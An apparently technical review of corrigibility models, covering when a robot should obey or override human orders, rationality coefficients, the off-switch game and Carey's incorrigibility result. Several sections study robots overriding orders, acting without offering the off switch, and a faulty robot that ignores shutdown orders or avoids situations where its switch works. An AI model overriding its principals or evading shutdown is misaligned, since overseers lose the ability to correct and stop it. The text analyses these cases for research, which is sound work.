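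Over 100 rounds, the autonomy advantage rose towards its maximum. Obedience fell from nearly 100% towards the proportion of orders that were optimal, as the robot came to obey only when the person was right.

In a second set of simulations, Milli and colleagues varied the person's reliability, using coefficients of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. They measured the advantage at the start and after 10, 100 and 500 rounds. As in the two-action example, the robot eventually gained a larger advantage with less reliable people, but took longer to reach it.

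The first simulation used a maximum-likelihood robot, not the posterior-mean robot of Theorem 1. Its results therefore show that a method that needs less computation can also do well, but they don't show how the optimal robot behaves in the early rounds. The simulated world also satisfies the model's assumptions exactly, because the person follows the noisy-rational formula and the robot knows every feature that matters. Under these conditions, the theorems already establish where the robot ends up, and the simulations mainly show how fast it gets there.

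### People who change their minds or are still learning

The model assumes that θ is fixed, so a robot using it treats a change of mind as a series of mistakes. Suppose a person orders A ten times, then comes to prefer B and orders B every time. A robot with no initial preference overrides the first nine orders for B. The evidence is level at the tenth and favors B only at the eleventh. Changing β makes no difference, because it affects the weight of old and new orders equally.

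A robot can avoid this by allowing for changes in the person's preference. If it assumes a 10% chance of a switch in each round, old orders gradually lose their influence. With β = 2, this robot is only 51% sure that A is still better after the first order for B, so it overrides that order but obeys the second. However, it never becomes as reliable as the original robot for people whose preferences stay the same.

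Chan and colleagues study the case of a person who doesn't yet know what they want. They use a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial and error in which each option, or arm, pays out at an unknown average rate. In each round, the person tells the robot which arm to pull, the robot pulls that arm or another, and the person sees the reward, while the robot sees only the requests.

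Here, following the majority can fail permanently. Chan and colleagues consider a person who always requests the arm that has given the best results so far, and prove that there are cases where this person and a majority-following robot settle on the wrong arm with positive probability. After a few unlucky results from the better arm, the person stops requesting it and never finds out that it is better, while the robot takes their consistent requests as strong evidence for the other arm. The robot can't correct the person's mistaken belief by averaging over orders that all reflect it. A blindly obedient robot would have the same problem, so the result doesn't show that obeying is better.

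The robot can help by trying each arm occasionally, but less and less often, so that the person gets enough experience of every arm to judge it well. Chan and colleagues prove that with this strategy, the proportion of rounds spent on worse arms falls to zero, as long as the person requests the arm with the best average to date more often than any other arm. These trials also override orders, but their purpose is to inform the person. The robot of Theorem 1 would never make them, because in its model the person already knows θ.

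Even a person who does badly alone can be ideal to assist. Someone who requests the same arm after a win and switches after a loss will keep returning to bad arms. But if each pull either wins or loses, the robot can infer each result from the person's next request, and Chan and colleagues prove that it can then do as well as if it saw the rewards itself. How much a robot gains from orders therefore depends on what it can infer from them, as well as on how often they are right.

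### When one action affects the next

Most real tasks don't consist of independent rounds. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a task with lasting consequences, helping a person build a house in the video game Minecraft. The assistant has to use what the person builds to infer which of more than 10^400 possible houses they have in mind. This is an assistance game, the type of model that includes cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

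A standard learning method, PPO, produced an assistant that did almost nothing. Early in training most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to avoid placing them. Laidlaw and colleagues got better results by training a network to predict the goal and the person's next actions, then planning with those predictions. Working with a simulated person, the resulting assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. Human participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. After a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant also removed others that were wrong for the same reason.

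The noisy-rational model did less well in this study. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one simulated person with a method that approximates the model, then compared the simulated person's predictions with real people's actions. The prediction error, measured by cross-entropy, was about 12, compared with about 2 for a model trained to imitate people. The simulated person also built too quickly, finishing 79% of a house in three minutes, while real participants finished 25%. A lower coefficient might have narrowed the gap, so this is evidence against only one version of the model, and it concerns building actions, not orders. For the final assistant, they used a simulated person that combined imitation with planning.

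When a robot's actions have lasting consequences, a person may also be unable to correct it in time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and two remain, one for each to place. The person wants either an L, which needs one block at the side and one on top, or a second shape, which needs both at the side.

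Suppose the robot gives the second shape a 20% chance, but the person wants it and starts by placing a block at the side. A perfectly rational person who wanted the second shape would always start there. One who wanted an L would do so half the time, because either block could come first. The move therefore only doubles the odds of the second shape, raising its probability to 33%. The robot still expects an L and puts its block on top. If the person had started on top, the robot would have put its block at the side, which also makes an L. No move gets the person the shape they want, and assuming a higher β doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes perfect rationality.

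The problem doesn't apply directly to orders, because in the supervision model the person could order the robot to place the last block at the side, which would make sense only for the second shape. But the problem still shows how a robot can misread someone who can't give another instruction before the outcome is fixed.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot should expect people to choose moves that teach it their goal. A person who wants an L would then start on top to avoid confusion, so a move at the side would clearly signal the second shape. This gives everyone a way to get the shape they want, whatever the robot believed at the start.

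But people may not be trying to teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that interpreting people literally is more robust when the robot may be wrong about whether they are teaching, and their experiments with human data support the result. In the block example, with a 20% prior on the second shape, the literal robot always builds an L, so it is right 80% of the time whether or not people teach. The robot that expects teaching is always right if people do teach. If they don't, half of those who want an L will start at the side and get the wrong shape, and the robot's success rate falls to 60%.

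## How estimation methods and a wrong rationality coefficient change obedience

The posterior-mean robot is optimal only if its prior and β are right, while the maximum-likelihood robot ignores the prior. A maximum a posteriori (MAP) robot acts on the single θ with the highest posterior probability, so it uses the prior but doesn't average over the posterior. Milli and colleagues prove that the choice of estimate affects how readily the robot obeys its first order and whether a wrong β changes what it does.

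### The first order

Suppose a passenger's first order is to drive at medium speed, and the car considers any weights on minutes saved and risk. At β = 1, the cautious passenger's weights of 1 and −2 give this order a probability of 66.5%. Doubling both weights raises the probability to 86.7%, and multiplying them by 5 raises it to 99.3%. Scaling them up further always improves the fit, so no θ fits best. This is why the maximum-likelihood estimate does not exist after one order, which is the first point in Theorem 4.

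Milli and colleagues fix this by capping the length of θ (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) at a number K. By Theorem 4, if any θ makes the first order best, there is a K for which the maximum-likelihood robot obeys. To prove this, they take a θ that makes the ordered action best and scale it up until the order's probability exceeds one half. If K is large enough to allow this θ, the best-fitting θ must give the order at least as high a probability. The ordered action is then more likely than any other, and under the noisy-rational formula the most likely action is also the most valuable, so the robot takes it.

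The maximum-likelihood robot obeys a first order whenever some θ makes the ordered action best. No robot that acts on an estimate of θ would carry out any other order, so none obeys more first orders. Milli and colleagues say this gives people the "benefit of the doubt" and count it in the method's favor. But the robot gives everyone the same benefit. A maximum-likelihood car would hand control to the child who hit the switch, because some θ makes manual driving best. In the earlier two-action example at β = 1, the maximum-likelihood robot would be right 73% of the time after one order, compared with 80% for the posterior-mean robot.

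Posterior-mean and MAP robots have no such guarantee, because the prior can outweigh the order. They can also disagree with each other. Milli and colleagues leave out their counterexamples, but one is easy to construct. Suppose either A is better by 3 or B is better by 1, the prior probability that A is better is 10%, and β = 1. An order for A raises that probability to 28%. The MAP robot acts on the more likely possibility and does B. The posterior-mean robot weighs a 28% chance of gaining 3 against a 72% chance of losing 1, and does A. The maximum-likelihood robot also does A, because the person would give this order 95% of the time if A were better and 27% of the time if B were.

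### Why a wrong β may not matter

Theorem 5 states that the maximum-likelihood robot takes the same actions whether or not it has the right β. The probability of a series of orders is

P(orders | θ) = Π exp(βθ·φ(ordered action)) / Σ exp(βθ·φ(b)),

where the product runs over the rounds and each sum runs over the actions b available in that round. The numbers β and θ appear only as the product βθ, which we can call η. The robot can find the best-fitting η without knowing β, then divide by β to get θ. If the true coefficient is β and the robot assumes β′ instead, its estimate is

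θ̂′ = η̂ / β′ = (β / β′) × θ̂.

A wrong β multiplies every estimated weight, and therefore every action's estimated value, by the same positive number, so the highest-valued action doesn't change. For example, if a person choosing repeatedly between actions A and B orders A three times out of four, the best-fitting difference in value is 1.10 at β = 1 and 2.20 at β = 0.5, and the robot does A in both cases.

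*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) makes the same point about choice data in general, which can identify only the product of β and the reward's scale. Milli and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Ziebart and colleagues' method works well without a separate coefficient. The argument also applies to actions with lasting consequences, because doubling every reward doubles every Q-value.

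*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers a learner that observes a person's whole policy, meaning the probability of every action in every state. If this learner uses the noisy-rational model, it infers a reward function that ranks all policies correctly, however wrong its β is. Most other errors matter far more, and even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor or the assumed effects of actions can make the learner infer a reward function nearly unrelated to the true one.

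By the second half of Theorem 5, a wrong β can change the posterior-mean robot's actions, as it did in the two-action example, where the robot started to obey at β = 1.39. The difference comes from the prior, which usually favors weights of a certain size. A robot that assumes half the true β needs weights twice as large to explain the same orders, which the prior makes less probable. With a normal prior centered on zero, halving β has the same effect on the robot's actions as cutting the prior variance to a quarter.

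If the prior were flat over weights of every size, a wrong β would only rescale the posterior mean, so the posterior-mean robot would be robust too. No ordinary probability distribution is flat in this way, but the posterior can still exist once the orders conflict enough. Robustness to a wrong β therefore comes from using an estimation method that favors no particular size of θ, and maximum likelihood is only one such method.

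### When the weights can't be rescaled

The bound in Theorem 4 conflicts with this requirement. A robot that assumes a tenth of the true β needs weights ten times as large, which K may rule out. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly that, in learning from demonstrations, a wrong coefficient amounts to a rescaled reward provided that the rescaled weights stay within the limit. If the true weights are within it, only an underestimate of β can cause a problem, because an overestimate makes the weights smaller.

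When the estimate of θ reaches a limit on its length, β affects the relative sizes of the weights as well as their scale. Suppose the car limits θ to a length of 3, enough to allow the cautious passenger's true weights, and its first order is for medium speed. At β = 1, it obeys. At β = 0.01, even the largest allowed weights make the passenger almost equally likely to order any of the three speeds, so the best fit depends mainly on how medium speed differs from the average of the three. Medium speed saves a third of a minute more than the average and adds a third of a unit less risk, so the car infers that a unit of risk matters only about 1.3 times as much as a minute saved. The true ratio is 2. Driving fast is better than driving at medium speed when the ratio is below 1.5, so the car overrides the order.

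This doesn't contradict Theorem 4, which guarantees only that a large enough K exists. The required K depends on the order and on the assumed β, so a designer can't choose one K in advance and expect it to work for every β.

Milli and colleagues recommend setting K to "some very large number", which mostly solves the problem. When the person chooses between two options, maximum-likelihood estimation is a form of logistic regression. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) describes how, when one set of weights can explain all the data, the solution approaches the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin as the penalty on large weights shrinks to zero. In the car example, a very large K similarly leads to weights that put medium speed equally far ahead of slow and fast, which makes a unit of risk matter 2.3 times as much as a minute,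 almost regardless of β. Once the orders conflict enough that no θ explains them all, the best-fitting θ is finite, and a large K has no effect.

Rescaling also fails if the robot already knows one of the weights. Suppose the car knows that each minute saved is worth 1 to the passenger and has to estimate only the weight on risk. The passenger orders fast over medium three times out of four. Fast saves 3 more minutes and adds 2 more units of risk, so the estimated weight on risk is −0.95 at β = 1 but only −0.40 at β = 0.5. Later, the car finds a shortcut that saves 2 minutes and adds 3 units of risk. It values the shortcut at −0.85 and avoids it if β = 1, but values it at +0.80 and takes it if β = 0.5.

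Theorem 5 also assumes that one β applies to every order. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns people's choices between AI outputs, proposes lowering β for comparisons where cognitive biases are likely to distort judgment. A similar adjustment could matter for orders. Suppose a person orders A once while alert, with β = 2, then orders B twice while tired, with β = 0.5. A maximum-likelihood robot that knows both coefficients does A, because the alert order counts for more than the two tired ones. If the robot uses a single β for all three orders, it does B, whatever the value. Getting both coefficients wrong by the same factor doesn't change the robot's choice, but getting their ratio wrong can.

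Finally, the robot must always take the action it thinks is best. Villin and colleagues study a learner that also acts with some randomness, and they evaluate it with a score that rewards randomness. The assumed coefficient sets the size of that reward, so a wrong coefficient leaves an error that no number of demonstrations can remove.

### The case for guessing low

Ghosal and colleagues' conclusion differs from that of Theorem 5. They find that β matters a great deal, and they advise designers who can't estimate it accurately to choose a value that is too low.

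In their main simulations, a robot learned how much a person valued each of four tile colors on a 10-by-10 grid from five pieces of feedback, which were demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, or decisions about when to stop the robot. It then acted on the posterior mean of those values. When the robot assumed β = 1 and the person was less reliable than that, it lost much more reward than a robot with the correct β. When the person was more reliable, the two robots did about equally well. Underestimating β increased the error in the estimated tile values but had little effect on which path the robot judged best.

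The results don't contradict Theorem 5, because Ghosal and colleagues considered only reward functions of length 1, so a robot that assumed too high a β couldn't compensate by inferring smaller weights.

A simple example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a car thinks its passenger is equally likely to be one of two types, each with a fixed reward function. The passenger is really the first type and has β = 1. Five times, the passenger orders the coast road instead of the motorway, which is better by 1 for the first type and worse by 0.2 for the second. On a different trip, the passenger makes a mistake and orders a route that is worse by 2 for the first type and better by 1 for the second. The car's conclusion depends on the β it assumes:

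| Assumed β | Probability of the first (true) type | Road the car takes next time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 54% | coast road |
| 1 | 65% | coast road |
| 5 | 3% | motorway |

At β = 5, a mistake that lowers the reward by 2 is so improbable that one outweighs five correct orders. Ghosal and colleagues prove this exponential fall in the true reward function's likelihood in their Proposition 3. Because a robot with a uniform prior also becomes more confident as β rises (their Proposition 2), one that assumes too high a β can become nearly certain of the wrong reward function. If the car could scale the first type's rewards down to a fifth, it would reach the same conclusion at β = 5 as at β = 1.

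Proposition 1 is meant to show that assuming a low β does no harm when the person is perfectly rational. According to the proposition, the true reward function is then a maximum-likelihood estimate for any assumed β. The proof shows only that a perfectly rational person's choice is the most probable choice given the true reward function. This doesn't establish the proposition, because another reward function could make the same choice more probable.

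Suppose A has one more unit of the first feature than B and is otherwise the same. With true weights of 0.6 and 0.8, A is better by 0.6, and at β = 1 the person orders A 65% of the time. Weights of 1 and 0 also have length 1 but make an order for A 73% likely, so they fit that order better than the true weights. Without a limit on length, the proposition also conflicts with Theorem 4, because scaling up the true weights always improves the fit.

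Assuming a low β can do harm even if the person never makes mistakes. The car that assumed β = 0.01 drove fast when the cautious passenger ordered medium speed, even though medium speed was the passenger's best option. A posterior-mean robot with a uniform prior over weights of length 1 would do the same. Errors like this can cancel out over many varied choices, which may be why underestimating β did so little damage in the simulations.

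Ghosal and colleagues also found a case in which underestimating β was harmful. The robot could choose what kind of feedback to request, and the simulated person was very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) but poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1). A robot that assumed β = 1 for every kind of feedback chose less useful requests because it underestimated how much it could learn from comparisons.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, provide further evidence for assuming a slightly low β. They tested every combination of true and assumed β in grid worlds, using four values that ranged from random to optimal behavior. Each test used 30 random seeds and gave the learner 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. With little data, the learner did best when it assumed the expert was less reliable than they were. The pattern was less simple with more data, but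 overall a slight underestimate still seemed better than an overestimate.

Bajgar and colleagues compared the probability the learner gave to the truly best action with how often the expert took it. This comparison doesn't measure how much reward a robot would lose by acting on what it had learned. Their prior also gave every square of the grid the same expected reward, whereas a robot deciding whether to override an order often has a prior that favors one action.

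### A prior that goes against the order

A robot that assumes a low β discounts orders. If its prior is uniform, it stays uncertain, which is why Ghosal and colleagues describe a low value as risk-averse. If its prior is strong, it stays confident in what it already believed and seems stubborn to the person.

The two-action example shows how the costs compare. As before, 20% of people want A, the robot knows this, and the stake is 1. Each person's true β is 1, but they now face the same choice repeatedly. The table shows how often the robot does the right thing after different numbers of orders:

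| Assumed β | After 1 order | After 5 orders | After 15 orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 (too low) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 (correct) | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 (too high) | 73% | 88% | 97% |

After one order, the robot does 7 percentage points worse with the overestimate and no worse with the underestimate. After 15 orders, it does less than 1 point worse with the overestimate and 18 points worse with the underestimate. The robot that assumes β = 10 does whatever the person has ordered most often, while the one that assumes β = 0.1 won't do A until it has received at least 14 more orders for A than for B. However high the assumed β, the robot in this example does no worse than if it followed the majority, but as the assumed β falls towards zero, it needs an ever larger majority to switch actions.

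Even for a single order, underestimating β can be worse than overestimating it. If people's true β were 2, their first order would be right 88% of the time. A robot that assumed β = 1 would still always do B, so it would be right only 80% of the time. Which error is worse depends on whether the person's true β is above or below the level at which the robot should start obeying, and designers who don't know β may not know which side it falls on.

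A low β also makes the robot depend more on its prior. If half of the people want A but the robot still assumes that only 20% do, the robot with β = 0.1 is right only 50% of the time, even after 15 orders. The robot with β = 10 is still right 73%, 88% and 97% of the time.

Guessing a low rationality coefficient therefore best suits a robot that has a weak prior about what the person wants, can't rescale its reward functions, and has to learn from varied choices that may include a large mistake. It is poor advice for a robot with a strong prior that will receive many orders about the same choice. A maximum-likelihood robot that can rescale θ freely doesn't need advice about whether to guess low or high.

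When a robot has a strong prior and faces occasional large mistakes, it can help to give the model a fixed error rate, like the 10% that Christiano and colleagues assumed for their raters. With 10% of orders treated as random, the car that assumes β = 5 is 95% sure of the passenger's true type after the five orders for the coast road and the one mistake, so it keeps to the coast road. The error rate lets the car give ordinary orders a lot of weight without letting one bad order override the rest.

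## The order to stop

In the examples so far, the robot hears an order and then decides whether to carry it out. A robot that might be told to stop must first decide whether to give the person a chance to give that order. It can announce its plan and wait for an answer, or it can go ahead at once, perhaps after disabling its off switch.

"Stop" is a simple order to model, because the choice set has only two options. If proceeding is worth U to the person and stopping is worth 0, the noisy-rational formula gives the probability that they let the robot proceed as

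π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)).

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot considering one action. The person knows the action's value U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only objective is to maximize value for the person, so staying on has no value in itself.

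The incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better alternative:

incentive = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

If the person's answer were unrelated to U, waiting could never help. For example, if the person approves a fixed 70% of proposals, waiting is worth 0.7 × E[U], which can't exceed both E[U] and 0. A robot therefore gains nothing by letting lightning, or a person pressing the switch at random, turn it off.

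A perfectly rational person approves the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields the larger of U and 0. This is at least as good as acting or switching off for every possible U, so waiting is also at least as good on average, which is Theorem 1 of the paper. Waiting is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

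*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for its user, and believes the booking's value is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, the user approves 60% of the time, and those bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, the assistant is 90% sure that the user wants the hotel, but asking is still slightly better, at 40.5 compared with 40 for booking without asking.

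A robot that is certain of U has much less reason to wait. If it knows that the action is worth 1, waiting is worth π(1), which is below 1 unless the person is sure to approve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that waiting is optimal for a robot certain of U only if the person is perfectly rational. Even then, waiting is only as good as acting, so any small downside to asking would lead the robot to act.

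### When the person can make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They consider it irresponsible to show the toddler "a big red off switch," because the car has fairly good information about what it should do and the toddler can't judge whether something is wrong.

To measure how a person's unreliability weakens the incentive, they assume that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a normal distribution and a smooth function π, a standard identity (Stein's lemma) gives

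E[U × π(U)] = μ × E[π(U)] + σ² × E[π′(U)],

where π′ is the slope of π, or how fast the chance of approval rises as the action gets better. If μ is positive, the robot's alternative to waiting is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves

σ² × E[π′(U)] − μ × (1 − E[π(U)]).

The last bracket is the probability that the person stops the robot. If μ is negative, the alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0, and the same steps give |μ| times the probability that the person tells the robot to go ahead. Both cases fit one formula:

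incentive to wait = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × Pr(correction),

where a correction is any answer that goes against what the robot would have done by itself.

The second term is the loss that corrections would cause if they were random, because each would replace the robot's best guess with an option that the robot expects to be worse by |μ|. The first term is the robot's gain from corrections not being random. It is large if the robot has a lot to learn (a high σ²) and the person's answers depend closely on U (a steep slope). If the slope is zero or negative on average, the robot never gains by waiting.

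Hadfield-Menell and colleagues divide U by their β, so their perfectly rational person has a β of 0. In the convention used here, the slope is β × π(U) × (1 − π(U)). The table shows the incentive when μ = 1:

| σ | β | σ² × E[slope] | \|μ\| × Pr(correction) | Incentive to wait | Robot's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | act |
| 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 | −0.13 | act |
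| 1 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.07 | wait |
| 1 | ∞ | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 | wait |
| 2 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.21 | wait |

At β = 1, doubling σ changes the robot's decision. If μ is 0, the robot expects no gain from acting on its own estimate, so it waits for anyone whose β is above zero.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that more uncertainty gives the robot a stronger incentive to preserve its off switch. This is always true if the person is perfectly rational, but it can fail if the person's choices are noisy. For example, if μ = 3 and β = 1, the incentive is −0.142 when the robot is certain of the action's value, −0.148 when σ is 1, and −0.077 when σ is 2. A little uncertainty makes it more likely that the action is only slightly good, which is when people most often stop a good action by mistake. Bad actions, which are worth stopping, get much probability only when σ is larger.

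### Why the robot waits only if it would obey

Suppose acting is worth +1 with probability 0.8 and −1 otherwise, so it is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. If the person answers correctly with probability q, waiting is worth 0.8q − 0.2(1 − q) = q − 0.2. Waiting is therefore at least as good as acting if q is at least 0.8. Under the noisy-rational formula, that requires β to be at least ln 4, or about 1.39.

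| β | Chance of a correct answer | Value of waiting | Value of acting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.79 | 0.60 |

In the earlier two-action example, ln 4 was also the β at which the robot began to obey an order that it had thought 20% likely to be right. The two thresholds match because waiting and acting lead to different results only if the person says "stop". If they approve, the robot proceeds either way. So when the robot compares waiting with acting, it is really asking whether stopping would be better in the cases where the person says "stop". That is the same question it would face after hearing the order. In general, for a robot that would otherwise act,

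incentive to wait = Pr("stop") × (expected benefit of stopping, given "stop").

A robot that would override "stop" therefore has no reason to offer the switch.

This depends on the game's rule that a robot that waits has to accept the answer. Neth points out that this rule makes waiting different from learning. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision if the decision-maker can still choose any option afterwards. If the robot could hear the answer and then choose any action, listening would never lower its expected value, but at β = 1 it would proceed even after hearing "stop".

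### How many wrong answers the robot will tolerate

In the second hotel example, where the assistant is 90% sure that the user wants the booking, asking beats booking by only 0.5. Neth supposes that the user gives the wrong answer with the same probability whatever the stakes. If that probability is above about 1.2%, the assistant books without asking. Wrong answers could come from a poor audio connection or from people misleading others, or themselves, about what they want.

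The noisy-rational formula makes the assistant more tolerant of the user's mistakes. For the same hotel, asking is worthwhile if β is at least about 0.15, and at that value the user answers wrongly about 8% of the time. Most of these mistakes are about bookings that would do little good or harm, so they do less damage than the mistakes in Neth's model. As with single orders, allowing for a fixed rate of slips makes the robot less deferential.

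The difference also matters for *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017), which drops both the normal distribution and the noisy-rational formula. It concludes that the robot's choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and how often the person answers correctly in each case. This works for the ±1 example, but it requires the chance of a mistake to be the same for all good actions and the same for all bad ones, which the paper doesn't state. For the hotel with β = 0.2, the value of asking calculated from the five numbers is 38.8, below the 40 from booking at once. The exact value is 40.2, because the errors are concentrated where little is at stake, which the average error rates don't capture.

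Neth's broader objection is that the right prior over reward functions is presumably as hard to specify as the right reward function. The off-switch game was meant to help designers who can't write down that function, but once answers can be wrong, whether the robot defers depends on its prior. Neth accepts the reply that a robot with a reasonable prior is right not to defer to an unreliable person, but notes that this is little comfort if the prior is strange.

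Neth also questions whether a robot would value learning at all. Good's theorem assumes a decision-maker that maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid free information because it could be misleading. Exact updating is also computationally hard, so a robot may have good reason to doubt that it will update correctly. Both objections apply even if the person never makes a mistake.

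### How uncertain should the robot be?

A designer who wants the robot to wait more often could make it less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulate this with a population of customers whose values for an action follow a normal distribution. Each customer gives the robot a noisy estimate of that value. The designer can program the robot to treat these estimates as noisier than they are, which makes it less certain of the customer's value and gives it more incentive to wait.

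The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. More uncertainty than that made it more deferential but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. A person in this game can reject a bad proposal but can't name a better one, so a robot that ignores much of what it knows about the customer wastes proposals.

In the ±1 example, making the robot underconfident can leave the person worse off even with a single action. Suppose the evidence supports an 80% chance that proceeding is good, but the designer makes the robot believe the chance is 60%. With β = 1, the robot now waits, and the person gets 0.53 on average instead of 0.60. Overconfidence can also leave the person worse off. A robot that believes the chance is 95% will wait only if β is at least 2.94, so it won't wait for a person with β = 2, who then gets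 0.60 on average instead of 0.68.

Making the robot assume that people are more reliable than they are has much the same effect as adding uncertainty. If it assumed a β of 5, the robot would wait for the person whose true β is 1, again losing 0.07. Neth doubts that this is a practical way to make a robot defer, because a robot that could not allow for people sending misleading signals would do badly at many real tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

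The designer's choice therefore depends on how much they trust the robot's model. If the model is right, extra deference only loses value. But if the robot may be overconfident for reasons the designer can't detect, it may be worth losing some value to have a robot that people can stop.

### A robot that learns before it decides

In the original game, the robot's belief about U is given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a stage in which the robot forms that belief. In a signalling game, an informed player sends a message to an uninformed player, who then acts. Here the message is a set of the person's preferences between pairs of options. The robot uses these preferences to estimate the person's utility function, then carries out a new option, keeps the status quo, or leaves the choice to the person.

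Benavoli and colleagues model errors in the person's preferences as normally distributed noise. This gives a curve much like the noisy-rational one, but with even fewer mistakes when the stakes are high. They confirm the main results of the original game. An uncertain robot always does best by deferring to a perfectly rational person. If the person can make mistakes, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, while an uncertain robot defers only if the expected benefit is large enough.

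They also ran 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew a random utility function, generated 30 noisy preferences from it, and had robots using four different estimation methods choose what to do. Robots that kept only the most probable utility function (the MAP estimate) never deferred. The other three methods kept a distribution over utility functions, with different degrees of approximation, and led to similar decisions.

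The theory already implies that the MAP robots would never defer, because a robot that acts on a single estimate treats that estimate as certain. The more useful finding is that a rough measure of uncertainty did nearly as well as one that takes much more computation.

The result also exposes a weakness in maximum-likelihood robots, which readily obey a first order. In the ±1 example, such a robot would obey "stop" if it heard it. But if it decides whether to wait by using only its current best estimate, it finds no benefit in waiting, because it doesn't consider in advance how the human's answer could change that estimate.

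Benavoli and colleagues show that deference is harder to secure when each message lowers the person's utility. In that case, a robot with no uncertainty won't defer even to a perfectly rational person. They also prove that the person does best by reporting their preferences honestly, because the robot is trying to maximize the person's utility. They note that in a single game with random errors, a person whose noisy judgment favors the worse option may have a reason to mislead the robot into favoring it too. They argue that misleading the robot would not be the best strategy over repeated games, but leave the proof to later work.

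Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, identify another way a person can seem unreliable. Suppose a passenger cares about both speed and safety but has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. If the car makes them choose between a faster route and a safer one, they may choose differently on different days. The car will infer that they make mistakes, even though they never choose a route that is worse in both respects. A car with no uncertainty then has a reason not to defer to them. Benavoli et al. propose letting people answer that they can't compare the options, and having the robot learn several utility functions instead of one.

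### Errors in the reward model

These results assume that the robot's model includes the truth. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examines what happens if it doesn't. CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game. Carey starts from the supervision model of Milli and colleagues and adds a chance that a programmer has made a mistake.

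The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 half the time and −50 the other half, and only the person knows which case applies. The robot's reward function also has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes the robot value the bad case at +54. The robot doesn't know that this can happen.

A robot with the error values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the person orders. The person loses 50 as a result in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5. They can gain at most 2, so no way of giving orders makes the robot worth using.

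Letting the person order a shutdown partway through doesn't help. The faulty robot is unsure whether continuing is worth 2 or 54, but both are better than shutting down, which is worth 0. Its uncertainty therefore gives it no reason to obey, and it treats the order as a mistake.

Carey explains that this doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, because they require a correct posterior. But people need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong, which can include the posterior.

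Making the robot uncertain about its reward function too would solve the problem for errors that the designers have thought of. If the faulty robot gave a 10% chance to the sign being wrong, and assumed that the person answers at random 1% of the time and correctly otherwise, one order to stop would make it about 91% sure that continuing would be disastrous, and it would shut down. Carey responds that a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all those possibilities is intractable. The shortcuts that make it tractable can contain errors too.

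Carey therefore considers hard-coding the robot to shut down when told. The person can then order the safe action first and a shutdown second. This gets them 1 if the robot works properly and 0 if it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid the situations in which the switch works if it can.

Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown creates other problems. A large fixed reward makes even a working robot shut down, so it does nothing useful. Another method gives the robot the same reward for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing. In Carey's version, trivial details then determine whether the robot accepts shutdown. It accepts if avoiding the switch would slightly reduce its reward, but it avoids the switch if doing so would slightly increase its reward.

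Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, along with incentives for the robot to leave it in place even if other parts of the system are wrong. Carey thinks this is feasible within the framework but doesn't give a complete design.

### Fully updated deference

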